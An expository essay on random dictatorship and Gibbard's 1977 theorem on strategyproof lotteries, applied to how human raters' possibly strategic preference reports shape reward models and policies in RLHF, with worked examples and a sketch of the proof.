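# Random dictatorship and Gibbard's 1977 theorem on strategyproof lotteries, applied to learning from human raters

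## How raters shape a model, and why some may misreport

Random dictatorship is a rule for group decisions that picks one member at random and adopts that member's favorite option. Under this rule, nobody can gain by lying about their preferences, and Gibbard (1977) proved in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* that very few other rules have this property. Gibbard was writing about voting, but the same problem now arises in training AI models, where developers have to make one model from the judgments of many people who disagree.

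### From choices to a trained model

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. The developer gives the model a prompt, which may be a single question or a whole conversation so far, has it write two answers, and asks a person, the rater, to pick the better one. When raters rank several answers at once, developers often convert the ranking into pairs. The practice was current as of July 2026, when Anthropic listed "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks in the system card for its model Claude Opus 5.

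Raters see only a tiny share of the answers a model might give, so the developer next fits a reward model, a function r that gives any answer to any prompt a score. The fit rests on the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of a rater preferring answer y to answer z depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The developer fits the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing a sum with one term per comparison, log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))). The term is close to zero when the chosen answer has a large lead, and it grows when the rejected answer scores higher.

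Last, the developer trains the policy, which is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability for each prompt. The aim is to maximize

average reward − (1/β) × KL(new policy ‖ starting policy).

The second term, the KL penalty, keeps the policy near its starting point. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the answers the new policy gives. A larger β means a weaker penalty. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the ideal solution, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(β × reward) and rescales the results to sum to 1. When β is large, a narrow lead among the raters can therefore make the model nearly certain to give one answer. If two answers start out equally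 likely and one has a reward 0.2 higher, that one ends up with 55% of the probability at β = 1 and 98% at β = 20.

If raters share a standard and make only occasional mistakes, fitting rewards to their comparisons is ordinary statistics. If they disagree, the fit means something different. Suppose that 60% of comparisons favor y over z. The Bradley–Terry fit gives y a lead of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, whether every rater is torn or a firm majority disagrees with a firm minority. Halpern and colleagues therefore treat reward fitting as a form of preference aggregation, and they identify the voting rule behind it as the Borda count. With unlimited data and an unconstrained score for every answer, the fitted rewards rank the answers by Borda score. If all pairs come up equally often, an answer's Borda score is the number of pairwise comparisons it wins, summed over all raters and rival answers.

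### How a false report can pay

A rater who cares what the final model does can easily game Borda scores. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C and another ranks them B, A, C. Honest reports give A and B three wins each. If the first rater falsely claims to prefer C to B, A keeps its three wins, B drops to two, and A alone has the top reward. The lie carries little risk, since C still comes last with one win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites this kind of incentive as a reason to treat data collection as mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for people who act in their own interest.

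Raters can still gain by misreporting when a system estimates each rater's preferences separately and then chooses what is best overall, as Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their example has two raters and two answers, a and b, each with two features that can be read as accuracy and warmth. Answer a has (1/2, 1/2) and b has (3/4, 0). A rater's reward parameters are the weights the rater puts on the features, and the rater's utility from an answer is the weighted sum. The true weights are (1, 0) for the first rater, who values only accuracy, and (0, 1) for the second.

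The method examined here, Pessimistic Social Welfare, estimates each rater's weights and picks the policy with the highest total utility, using cautious estimates where data are scarce. The example assumes enough data for the method to recover the reported weights exactly.

| | Answer a | Answer b |
|---|---|---|
| First rater, true weights (1, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Second rater, true weights (0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 |
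| **Total, honest reports** | **1** | **3/4** |
| First rater, reported weights (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| **Total after the false report** | **1/2** | **3/4** |

If both raters report honestly, *a* wins and the first rater's utility is 1/2. If the first rater instead reports (1, −1), pretending to dislike warmth, *b* leads by 3/4 to 1/2 and the policy answers *b*. The first rater's true utility rises to 3/4, while the second rater's falls from 1/2 to zero, so the true total drops from 1 to 3/4.

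The first rater does prefer b, and the false report only overstates the strength of that preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater with a true lead of 1/4 for b picks b in 56% of comparisons, while the reported lead of 3/4 corresponds to 68%. The first rater can therefore misreport by picking b somewhat more often than they honestly would, and nobody inspecting single choices could identify any of them as false. The same exaggeration can change the result in ordinary RLHF, which pools all choices. The second rater picks b 38% of the time. If both raters judge the pair equally often, b wins 47% of the pooled comparisons when the first rater is honest and 53% when they exaggerate, so a policy that picks the option with the higher reward switches from a to b.

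MaxMin-RLHF, a method that maximizes the utility of the worst-off rater, has the same weakness. To show this, Kleine Buening and colleagues keep the same two answers but change the second rater's weights to (1/2, 1/2). When both raters report honestly, a gives each of them 1/2 and b gives the second rater only 3/8, so the method picks a. If the first rater instead reports (1, −1), a appears to give that rater 0. The method then switches to b, which raises the first rater's actual utility from 1/2 to 3/4.

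A misreport can reduce total welfare by far more than the liar gains. In another example from the same paper, every rater but one cares about a feature that answer a has in abundance. The remaining rater cares about a feature that answer b has very little of, but claims to care strongly about a third feature, which b has plenty of and no rater values. Pessimistic Social Welfare then picks b. The liar gains very little, while total welfare falls from nearly its maximum to nearly zero.

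Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that pooled RLHF gives raters no reason to misreport in one special case. They assume that each rater's utility is a weighted sum of known features, as in the example above. Raters must choose without noise, so that someone who only slightly prefers b still picks b every time. The same questions must come up equally often in training and in use. The finished model must choose between two answers with the fitted Bradley–Terry probabilities instead of always picking the higher-scoring one. Every choice then already counts at full strength, so raters cannot exaggerate. But real raters are inconsistent, and a weak KL penalty pushes the policy toward the top-scoring answer, so a developer should not assume that the case applies.

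These proofs don't measure how many raters lie. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists strategy, ideology, inattention and the way platforms select their contractors as possible influences on raters' feedback. Labels can also mislead when nobody intends it. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that people often answer without holding an opinion, or construct one on the spot. When they filtered out the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A better voting rule can't fix this, because removing a reason to lie doesn't give raters preferences they lack. Incentives probably matter most where raters have a stake in the result, for instance when a developer invites the public or an affected group to shape a model.

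### Strategyproof rules, with and without chance

Defining when a rule gives raters no reason to lie requires a way to compare uncertain outcomes. A lottery assigns each option a probability, with the probabilities summing to one. A rater's expected utility from a lottery is the sum of each option's utility times its probability. A ranking alone does not determine which lottery a rater prefers. Someone who values three answers at 1, 0.6 and 0 would rather have the middle answer for certain (0.6) than a coin flip between the best and the worst (0.5). Someone with the same ranking who values the middle answer at 0.4 would take the coin flip.

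A rule is strategyproof if no rater can raise their own expected utility by misreporting, whatever the others report. This is a strict standard. Gibbard counts a voting rule as manipulable if one person would gain by a false ballot in even one possible combination of ballots and utilities, however unlikely. By the same standard, a single two-rater example is enough to show that Pessimistic Social Welfare is not strategyproof. Raters under a strategyproof rule don't need to guess what the others will report, because reporting honestly is always at least as good for them as misreporting.

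Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, independently proved what is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It covers rules that pick a single option from people's rankings without using chance. If three or more options can win under such a rule, then either someone can manipulate it or it is a dictatorship, in which one fixed person always gets their favorite among the options that can win.

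The theorem does not cover rules that use chance, so a lottery seemed like a possible way around it. When a rule leaves nothing to chance, a rater's report either changes the outcome or has no effect, and which of these happens can depend on what the others report. This dependence creates an opportunity for strategic reporting. With a lottery, a designer can instead give each rater a fixed share of the probability that no other rater's report can change. Many voting rules already break ties by lot, and Gibbard had argued that the outcomes of such rules are lotteries. The natural hope was for a rule that uses the votes to select the best options in some reasonable way and then draws among them. The 1977 theorem showed that such a rule would still give some raters a reason to misreport, though drawing a single ballot at random would not.

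Suppose ten raters must choose among three candidate models. Six like model A best, three like B and one likes C. Random dictatorship with equal chances gives A a probability of 60%, B 30% and C 10%. The lone supporter of C gains nothing by naming B as a compromise with a better chance against A. This rater's report matters only if this rater is drawn, and then naming B would select B instead of C.

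In the two-rater example, a fair draw gives answers a and b half the probability each. The first rater can expect 5/8 and the second 1/4, for a total of 7/8. If the first rater reports (1, −1), nothing changes, because b was already that rater's favorite. The total is below the 1 that Pessimistic Social Welfare reaches if everyone is honest, but above the 3/4 it reaches after the lie. The draw does much worse in other cases, and Kleine Buening and colleagues prove a severe worst-case limit on the welfare of every strategyproof method.

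A developer who wants honest reports first needs to know which rules are strategyproof when there are three or more options. With random dictatorship, the developer must then decide whether to draw one rater for the whole model, for each answer, for each comparison or for each training step. The reward fit and the KL penalty may restore a reason to misreport that the draw had removed, so the developer needs to check the finished procedure as a whole. The draw also lowers welfare when it selects a rater whose favorite most others dislike, and it adds variance because a different draw would have produced a different model.

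## Gibbard's theorem on randomized rules that give no reason to misreport

Gibbard's theorem is about decision schemes, which are rules that turn raters' rankings of a finite set of options into a lottery that picks exactly one option. Each rater ranks all the options without ties, and the lottery's probabilities depend only on these rankings. Three options can be ranked in six ways, so a decision scheme for five raters is a table of 6⁵ = 7,776 lotteries, one for each way the five raters could rank the options. Rules that don't use chance are also decision schemes, since they give one option a probability of 1.

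### Three strategyproof schemes

Gibbard begins with three examples:

- Ballot draw: put all the ballots in a hat, draw one, and choose the option at the top of it. This is random dictatorship with equal chances.
- Pair draw: collect the ballots, draw two of the options from a hat, and use the ballots to decide between those two by majority vote.
- Coin toss: flip a coin to decide whether to use the ballot draw or the pair draw.

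Suppose that five raters rank options a, b and c. Two rank them a, b, c, two rank them c, b, a, and one ranks them b, a, c. Under the ballot draw, an option's probability is the share of raters who rank it first. Under the pair draw, the three pairs are equally likely. Option b beats both a and c by three votes to two, so it wins whenever it is in the pair. If the pair is a and c, a wins, also by three to two. The coin toss gives each option the average of its probabilities under the two draws.

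| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot draw | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Pair draw | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 0.367 | 0.433 | 0.2 |

Under the ballot draw, a rater who prefers a but ranks b first only moves their fifth of the probability from a to b, which lowers their expected utility.

Under the pair draw, the ballots do not affect which pair is drawn, and each ballot counts as a vote for whichever of the two options it ranks higher. A false ranking can change the result only if it reverses the rater's true order of those two and the vote is decisive, and then the rater gets the option they like less. Suppose one of the raters with the ranking a, b, c tries to lower b's chances by reporting a, c, b. Option c now beats b by three to two, and the other two contests stay the same. Each option now has a one-third chance of winning, so the rater has moved a third of the probability from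 their second choice to their last.

The coin toss is strategyproof because a rater's expected utility from it is the average of the expected utilities from the two draws. A lie could raise that average only by raising at least one of the two, and no lie can raise either. Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2022) make the same argument for any two strategyproof schemes mixed in fixed proportions in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*.

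The lie that failed under the pair draw can benefit the liar if the group instead chooses the option with the highest Borda score and breaks ties by lot. With honest ballots, b gets six pairwise wins, a five and c four, so b wins. After the lie, each option has five and an equal chance of winning. If the liar values a at 1, b at 0.3 and c at 0, the lie raises their expected value from 0.3 to about 0.43.

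### What the theorem states

According to the theorem, every strategyproof scheme is built from two kinds of simple rule. In a one-voter rule, which Gibbard calls "unilateral", only one fixed rater's ballot can affect the lottery. In a two-option rule, which he calls "duple", only two fixed options can have a nonzero probability, however the raters vote.

A scheme d is a probability mixture of schemes d₁, …, dₘ if there are positive weights α₁, …, αₘ, summing to 1, such that for every option x and every set of ballots P

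d(x, P) = α₁d₁(x, P) + … + αₘdₘ(x, P).

The weights don't depend on the ballots, so a developer could run the mixture by picking one rule at random with these weights and then applying it. With five raters and three options, the ballot draw is a mixture of five one-voter rules with weight 1/5 each, and the pair draw is a mixture of three two-option rules with weight 1/3 each. The coin toss between the two draws mixes all eight rules, with weight 1/10 on each one-voter rule and 1/6 on each two-option rule.

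In its weak form, the theorem gives a necessary condition:

*If a decision scheme is strategyproof, it is a probability mixture of decision schemes, each of which is a one-voter rule or a two-option rule.*

The condition isn't sufficient. A rule that gives a fixed rater the option at the bottom of their ballot is a one-voter rule, but the rater should submit their ranking upside down. A vote between a and b in which the option with fewer votes wins is a two-option rule with the same fault. The full form excludes such cases:

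*The strategyproof decision schemes are exactly the probability mixtures in which every component is localized, nonperverse, and either a one-voter rule or a two-option rule.*

A scheme is localized if the total probability of a rater's top few options never changes when the rater reorders options within that group or within the rest. It is nonperverse if moving an option up one place on a ballot never lowers that option's probability. Both upside-down rules are perverse. The highest-Borda-score rule is not localized. In the example, the liar kept a in first place and reordered only the options below it, yet a's probability rose from zero to one third.

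Later papers often state the theorem more briefly. Brandt and colleagues, for example, include strategyproofness in their definitions of one-voter and two-option rules, so in their version a scheme is strategyproof exactly when it is a mixture of such rules.

The theorem guarantees that a strategyproof scheme can be broken down into strategyproof parts in at least one way, but other ways of breaking down the same scheme may produce manipulable parts. Brandt and colleagues give the example of a scheme that ignores all ballots and picks an option uniformly at random. With three options, this is the same as giving one particular rater their favorite with probability 1/3 and otherwise drawing uniformly from the other two. On its own, the second part would reward that rater for ranking their worst option first. So a developer who finds a manipulable step inside a randomized procedure has not shown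 that the whole procedure is manipulable.

The result also depends on rankings without ties. If raters may declare options equal, a serial dictatorship is a counterexample. One fixed rater gets their favorite, and if several options tie for first, a second fixed rater chooses among them. Nobody can gain by lying, but the rule isn't a mixture of one-voter and two-option rules, because the second rater's ballot counts only when the first rater's top options tie. Gibbard thinks allowing ties makes little difference, because whenever nobody declares one, any strategyproof rule that allows ties gives the same lottery as some fixed mixture of one-voter and two-option rules.

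### One-voter rules that are not dictatorships

A dictator in Gibbard's sense always gets their favorite of all the options. A one-voter rule can give a rater less, for instance by letting a fixed rater choose only from a fixed menu of a and b. A rater who likes c best then gets whichever of a and b they rank higher, so they have no reason to misreport. A menu like this arises when a developer excludes an unsafe candidate model before collecting ballots.

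A one-voter rule can also be random. *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, 2013) describes a rule that tosses a coin between a fixed rater's first and second choices. The rater gains nothing by swapping those two, because they have equal chances, and moving another option into the top two replaces at least one of them with something worse. More generally, a rule can give fixed probabilities to a rater's first, second and third places, as long as the probabilities never increase down the ballot. If second place had probability 0.6 and first place 0.4, the rater would gain by listing their favorite second.

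A developer can apply such rules to a randomly drawn rater. In the five-rater example, choosing between the drawn rater's top two options by coin toss gives probabilities of 0.3 for a, 0.5 for b and 0.2 for c. Option b's probability was only 0.2 in the ballot draw, and it rises here because every rater ranks b first or second.

Giving a randomly drawn rater's first, second and third choices probabilities of 2/3, 1/3 and 0 selects a with probability 0.333, b with 0.4 and c with 0.267. These are the options' shares of the 15 pairwise wins. Drawing an option in proportion to its Borda score is therefore strategyproof, although choosing the option with the highest score is not. Drawing a rater and a pair of options at random, then choosing the option that rater prefers, produces the same lottery.

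Two-option rules can also use a threshold higher than a majority. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen consider rules that draw a pair of options, require this larger number of votes for a win, and toss a coin if neither option reaches it. If the threshold is four of the five raters, every contest in the example ends in a coin toss, and each option wins with probability one third.

For a developer who wants to treat all raters alike and all options alike, the economist Salvador Barberà found a simpler description, which Brandt and colleagues restate. Every strategyproof scheme with both kinds of equal treatment is a mixture of just two components. For n raters and m options they work as follows:

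- The first component looks at places on the ballots. Each rater adds a₁ to the probability of their first choice, a₂ to that of their second, and so on. These numbers never increase down the ballot and sum to 1/n.
- The second looks at pairwise counts. An option gains bₖ for each rival to which k raters prefer it. A larger k never lowers bₖ, and bₖ + bₙ₋ₖ = 2/(m(m − 1)).

In the ballot draw, a₁ is 1/n and the other place values are zero. With five raters and three options, bₖ in the pair draw is 1/3 when k is at least 3 and zero otherwise. The draw in proportion to Borda scores can be described either way, with place values of 2/15, 1/15 and 0, or with bₖ = k/15.

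Which component a developer should prefer depends on the goal. *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015) shows that the best strategyproof rules randomize over dictatorships when the aim is to choose options that many people rank first, and over majority votes between two options when the aim is to avoid options that many people rank last. In the five-rater example, three raters put c last. The ballot draw selects c with probability 0.4, while the pair draw never selects it.

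### Zeckhauser's earlier claim

Gibbard was answering a claim about how narrow the class of honest voting systems is. Zeckhauser (1973), in *Voting Systems, Honest Preferences and Pareto Optimality*, began with systems that ask only for each voter's favorite option, and called the ballot draw the "random dictator system". Zeckhauser argued that every honest system of this kind gives each voter a fixed share of the probability, which goes to the option they name, and splits any remaining probability among the options in amounts that no ballot can change.

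Under a rule that gives no reason to misreport, switching a vote from A to B cannot change the probability of a third option, C. Suppose the switch lowered C's probability. A voter who only slightly prefers A to B and detests C would then vote for B. Another voter with the same ranking, who finds B almost as bad as C, would still vote for A. The ballots would no longer show who likes A best.

To elicit complete rankings, Zeckhauser proposed giving each voter q ballots for their first choice, r for their second, s for their third and so on, with q > r > s, and then drawing one ballot as before. With three options and q, r and s equal to 2, 1 and 0, each option's chance of winning is proportional to its Borda score. Zeckhauser concluded that "only variants of the random dictator system" would elicit honest rankings.

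Gibbard replied in a footnote that the pair draw is a counterexample, if "variants" means systems of the form that Zeckhauser had just described. Under Zeckhauser's ballots, a voter who switches b and c moves the same amount of probability however the others vote, whereas under the pair draw the amount depends on the other votes. In the five-rater example, b leads c by three votes to two, so a single switch from b to c moves a third of the probability, but it would move nothing if b led by five to none. No mixture of one-voter rules can behave like this, because each ballot contributes to such a mixture independently of the others.

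Zeckhauser's criterion was stricter than Gibbard's. It required voters with different preferences to fill in different ballots, whereas a strategyproof rule may leave a rater indifferent between the truth and a lie. The ballot draw, for example, gives raters no reason to rank their second and third choices carefully. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) describes a rule that does. The rule draws a voter at random and picks their j-th choice among m options with probability proportional to m − j, so every false ranking strictly lowers the voter's expected utility. Zeckhauser's claim fails even under the stricter criterion. A coin toss between this rule and the pair draw also makes every false ranking lower the voter's expected utility, but it isn't a variant of random dictatorship in Zeckhauser's sense.

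Zeckhauser went on to ballots that report utilities as well as rankings. Suppose that a single voter values three options at 1, y and 0 and reports z as the value of the middle one. In one of Zeckhauser's examples, the best option gets probability 0.6 − 0.05z², the middle one gets 0.25 + 0.1z, and the worst gets the rest. The voter's expected utility is

0.6 − 0.05z² + y(0.25 + 0.1z),

which is highest at z = y, so the voter does best by reporting the true value. The 1977 theorem does not cover this rule, because two voters with the same ranking can get different lotteries. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005), in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, explain why utility ballots are harder to analyze. When a voter switches two neighboring options in a ranking, a strategyproof scheme can change the probabilities of only those two, but a change in one reported utility can shift the probabilities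 of all the options.

*Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) extended the theorem beyond rankings to rules that offer each voter finitely many ballots. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen note that this excludes rules under which voters report exact utilities, and in 2013 they described the full characterization of such strategyproof rules as an open problem.

### Whether these rules are any good

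Gibbard called the three example schemes "unattractive" and judged every mixture of one-voter and two-option rules "grossly defective" as a way for a community to decide. All of them in effect either pick one ballot at random and ignore the other ballots, or pick two options at random and ignore the other options.

In Zeckhauser's example, two voters value options A, B and C at 1, 0.9, 0 and at 0, 0.9, 1. The ballot draw never picks B and gives each voter an expected utility of 0.5, although B for certain would give them both 0.9. The pair draw may leave out an option that everybody wants. If all raters agree on the best of ten options, the pair includes that option only 20% of the time.

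No mixture can remove these faults entirely. Brandt and colleagues prove that with at least three raters and m ≥ 3 options, no strategyproof scheme can guarantee a probability above 2/m to an option that beats every other by majority vote. The pair draw reaches this limit, as in the five-rater example, where b's probability is 2/3. Lederer, in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, concludes that strategyproof schemes either are unfair to voters or options or rely heavily on chance, which rules them out for many applications. For example, under the ballot draw with 100 raters, an option that 99 of them rank last can have a 1% chance of winning.

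Other researchers read the theorem more favorably. Brandt (2017), in *Rolling the Dice*, considers it "much more positive" than the 1973 result for rules without chance, because picking the dictator at random with equal chances treats everyone fairly, unlike a fixed dictator. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen attribute a similar view to Barberà, that the class of rules the theorem allows is rich and contains many reasonable ones. They add that choosing among these rules requires a measure of quality.

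The two camps partly use different standards. A random draw compares poorly with a good voting rule applied to honest ballots, but voters may not submit honest ballots if they can manipulate the rule. The harm from chance also depends on how a group uses the lottery. Brandt points out that the probabilities can represent shares of something divisible, such as time or a budget, so that no single unlucky draw can impose an option most people reject. A policy that answers the same prompt many times may be closer to that case than a one-time election is.

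## How to test a rule, and why the theorem holds

Finding the mixture behind a rule can be hard, so the theorem alone is an awkward way to check a proposed rule. Gibbard also proves that a rule is strategyproof if and only if it is localized and nonperverse. A developer can check both conditions from the rule's probabilities, without knowing the raters' utilities or the mixture.

### The two tests

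Each test compares the lotteries before and after one rater changes their ballot while the others keep theirs. A rule is localized if reordering options within the rater's top group, or below it, does not change the group's total probability. It is nonperverse if moving an option up never lowers that option's probability.

The localized test has an equivalent form that is easier to apply, which Brandt and colleagues use as the definition. When a rater swaps two neighboring options x and y, the probability of every other option must stay the same. To derive this from the group version, take any other option z and let W be the set of options ranked above z. Because x and y are neighbors, they are either both in W or both below z. W therefore stays at the top of the ballot after the swap, and so does W together with z, so neither group's total probability changes. The probability of z is the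 difference between these totals, so it doesn't change either. Conversely, the group version follows from the swap version because a rater can reorder a group by swapping neighbors inside it. Each swap only moves probability between two members of the group, so the group's total stays the same.

This form makes testing much easier. With five options, each rater has 119 possible misreports, and each might benefit the rater on some utility scales but not on others. With this form, each ballot has only four pairs of neighboring options to swap, and the tests don't involve utilities.

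If a rule is not localized, Gibbard shows how to construct a rater who gains by lying. Take two ballots with the same top group X, and suppose that X has probability p under one and p + ε under the other. Now consider a rater whose honest ballot is the one that gives p. This rater values every option in X at 1 or slightly more, but less than 1 + ε, and every other option at 0 or slightly more, but less than ε. The honest ballot is worth less than

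(1 + ε)p + ε(1 − p) = p + ε,

while the false ballot is worth at least p + ε. The rater hardly cares which member of X wins, so a higher chance of getting one of them outweighs everything else.

If a rule is localized but perverse, a rater can sometimes gain by lying, whatever utilities fit their ranking. Some rater can lower an option y's probability by ε by moving y above its neighbor x. Because the rule is localized, no other option's probability changes, so x's probability rises by ε. If the rater prefers x to y, their expected utility rises by ε times the difference in utility between the two. The one-voter rule that gives first place a probability of 0.4 and second place 0.6 has this fault, with ε = 0.2.

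A rule that passes both tests is strategyproof, because a rater can turn the honest ballot into any false one by swapping neighbors. The rater first moves the false ballot's top option up to first place, then its second option up to second place, and so on. For example, to turn a, b, c into c, a, b, the rater moves c past b and then past a. Each swap raises an option above one that the rater truly prefers. Under the localized test, only those two options can exchange probability, and under the nonperverse test, any probability that shifts goes to the option moving up, which the rater likes less. So no swap can raise the rater's expected utility.

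### Why sharpening the vote shares breaks the guarantee

A developer who thinks the ballot draw gives unpopular options too much probability might instead make each option's probability proportional to the square of its number of first-place votes. Of the five raters from before, two rank the options a, b, c; two rank them c, b, a; and one ranks them b, a, c. This last rater values b at 1, a at 0.9 and c at 0. The table shows what happens if that rater falsely reports a, b, c.

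| | a | b | c | Last rater's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-place votes, honest | 2 | 1 | 2 | |
| Probability, honest | 4/9 | 1/9 | 4/9 | 0.511 |
| First-place votes, false report | 3 | 0 | 2 | |
| Probability, false report | 9/13 | 0 | 4/13 | 0.623 |

The rater has only swapped a and b, but c's probability falls from 4/9 to 4/13, so the rule is not localized. The group {a, b} is at the top of both ballots, yet its probability rises from 5/9 to 9/13. Moving one vote from b to a lowers b's square by 1 and raises a's by 5, so the total of the squares rises from 9 to 13 while c's square stays at 4. Under the ballot draw, c's probability would have stayed at 2/5.

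The squared rule passes the nonperverse test, since gaining a first-place vote always helps an option. With two options, passing this test is enough to make a rule strategyproof, because there is no third option whose probability could change. With at least three options and three raters, the squared rule is not strategyproof, and a developer who checked only that more support never hurts an option would miss the problem.

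Brandt and Lederer (2024) note in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* that the same happens with every power of the votes other than 1, including powers below 1, which flatten the shares instead of sharpening them. With square roots, the incentive is reversed. If three raters honestly rank a first and two rank c first, one of a's supporters can shrink c's share by voting for b instead. If that rater values a at 1, b at 0.9 and c at 0, the lie raises their expected utility from 0.55 to 0.60.

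Raters can gain more by lying when the rule is sharper. In the five-rater example, the last rater still values b at 1 and c at 0, but the value of a now varies.

| Rule | The false report pays if a is worth more than |
|---|---|
| Ballot draw | never pays |
| Votes to the power 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Votes squared | 0.45 |
| Votes cubed | 0.20 |
| Most votes wins, ties broken by lot | 0 |

Developers can sharpen probabilities without intending to change the voting rule, for instance by sampling a model's answers at a low temperature.

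Brandt and Lederer show that these rules meet a weaker standard, first considered by Postlewaite and Schmeidler in 1986. Under it, a lie counts as successful only if it raises expected utility on every utility scale that fits the rater's ranking. Every rule based on a positive power of the first-place votes meets this standard. In the example, the false report reduces b's probability from 1/9 to zero, so it would hurt a rater who cares almost only about b. The result is useful for someone who wants a rule close to plurality voting, but it offers limited protection, because a rater has only one utility scale and probably knows roughly what it is. They can therefore lie whenever doing so raises their expected utility on that scale.

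Lederer instead asks which utility scales make a sharpened rule safe. One rule picks an option outright if at most k raters rank something else first, and otherwise uses the ballot draw. Raters have no reason to lie if the utility gap between their first and second choices is at least k times the gap between their second and last choices. With five raters and k = 2, three first-place votes are enough to win outright. The last rater in the example can then guarantee that option a wins by voting for it, which benefits that rater if a is worth more than 1/3 to them. Another rule picks the option that a majority ranks first or, if no option has a majority, draws uniformly from all options that anyone ranks first. With three options, this rule is safe for raters who value their second choice no more than halfway between their last and their first.

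Both rules fail when raters are close to indifferent between their two favorites, and Lederer proves that this problem is general. Suppose a rule never picks an option that every rater ranks below the same alternative, and gives raters no reason to lie when the gap between their first and second choices is at most ε/2 times the gap between their second and third. Such a rule cannot guarantee a probability above ℓ/n + ε to an option that ℓ of the n raters rank first. With ε = 0.1, an option with 60% of the first-place votes is guaranteed at most a 70% chance of being picked. Raters who compare several good answers from a language model may often find the best two nearly equal, so a developer can't easily rule out such raters.

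### How the proof takes a scheme apart

The proof of the theorem builds on the swap test. When a rater moves y up past its neighbor x, a strategyproof scheme can only shift probability from x to y. The effect of the swap is the amount of probability shifted. Since raters can turn any set of ballots into any other by swapping neighbors, the lottery for one set of ballots and the effects of all the swaps determine the whole scheme. Gibbard works out what these effects can depend on.

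Other raters' ballots can influence the effect of swapping x and y only through how they rank x against y. Gibbard calls this property "pairwise isolated". Suppose that one rater is about to swap x and y, and another first swaps a different pair, such as y and z. The second rater's swap cannot change the probability of x, whether it happens before or after the swap of x and y. So x loses the same amount either way, and y gains what x loses. Every other pair leaves out x or y, so the same argument applies to whichever one is left out.

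The effect also splits into two terms, which makes the scheme "decomposable" in Gibbard's terminology. For a given rater k and a given pair,

effect = γ(how everyone ranks x against y) + δ(k's own ballot).

In other words, if the others change their minds about x and y, the effect of k's swap changes by the same amount wherever k ranks x and y.

To prove this, Gibbard compares two sets of ballots in which rater k votes the same way but the others rank x against y differently. By isolation, the others can all move x and y to the bottom of their ballots, keeping their order, without changing the effect of k's swap. Rater k can either swap x and y where they stand, or move y to the bottom, move x down to just above it, swap them there, and bring them back up. Both routes end at the same ballot. Along the second route, Gibbard tracks the difference between y's probabilities under the two sets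 of ballots. Moving y past another option z has the same effect under both, because everyone else ranks z above y in both. Moving x past z does not affect y. So only the swap at the bottom can change the difference, and the size of that change doesn't depend on where k originally placed the pair.

Next, the proof separates out what each rater controls alone. For each option x, Gibbard compares x's probability under k's actual ballot with its probability after k moves x to the bottom. The size of the drop depends on the other raters' ballots, and the smallest possible drop defines k's unilateral component:

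dₖ(x) = minimum over the others' ballots of [d(x, k's ballot) − d(x, k's ballot with x moved to the bottom)].

This is the minimum probability that k guarantees x by ranking it where they do, whatever ballots the others cast. It depends only on k's ballot.

The component dₖ must also pass the two tests. To prove that it does, Gibbard shows that a swap's effect in dₖ is the smallest effect the same swap can have in d. This requires a single set of ballots from the other voters that minimizes both the effect of raising y from the bottom to just below x and the effect of then raising it past x. Such a set exists because, by isolation, the first effect depends only on how the other voters rank y against options other than x, and the second depends only on how they rank y against x.

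A constant part comes from d₀(x), the probability of choosing x when every rater ranks it last. The localized test implies that this probability doesn't depend on how the raters order the other options.

Subtracting the constant part and all the unilateral components leaves a remainder. In it, the effect of a swap is

(γ + δ) − (smallest γ + δ) = γ − smallest γ,

so the term for k's own ballot cancels. The remaining effect depends only on how the raters rank x against y. It is never negative, and an option that everyone ranks last has probability zero in the remainder. Raising that option step by step builds up its probability from separate contributions, one for each rival, and each contribution depends only on how the raters rank the option against that rival. The remainder is therefore a sum of two-option rules, with one for each pair. To find the rule for a pair y and z, Gibbard moves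 both options to the bottom of every ballot and reads off their probabilities in the remainder, c_yz.

The complete formula is

d(x) = d₀(x) + Σₖ dₖ(x) + Σ c_yz(x),

where the last sum runs over all pairs of options. Each part has a fixed total probability, its weight. Dividing the part by its weight turns it into a decision scheme, and the weights become the probabilities of the mixture. The constant part counts as a one-voter rule, since no second rater's ballot affects it.

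### Decomposing a small scheme

Suppose three raters choose among a, b and c. The scheme draws two options at random and holds a noisy vote between them. An option with 0, 1, 2 or 3 votes wins with probability 1/8, 1/4, 3/4 or 7/8, respectively. Each extra vote raises an option's chance of winning, and the ballots don't affect which pair is drawn, so the scheme is strategyproof.

The raters rank the options a, b, c; b, a, c; and c, a, b. Option a gets two votes against each other option, and b gets two votes against c. Since each pair comes up a third of the time, a wins with probability (3/4 + 3/4)/3 = 1/2. Option b wins with probability (1/4 + 3/4)/3 = 1/3, and c with probability 1/6.

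An option that everyone ranks last still wins each of its two contests with probability 1/8, so the constant part gives every option (1/8 + 1/8)/3 = 1/12.

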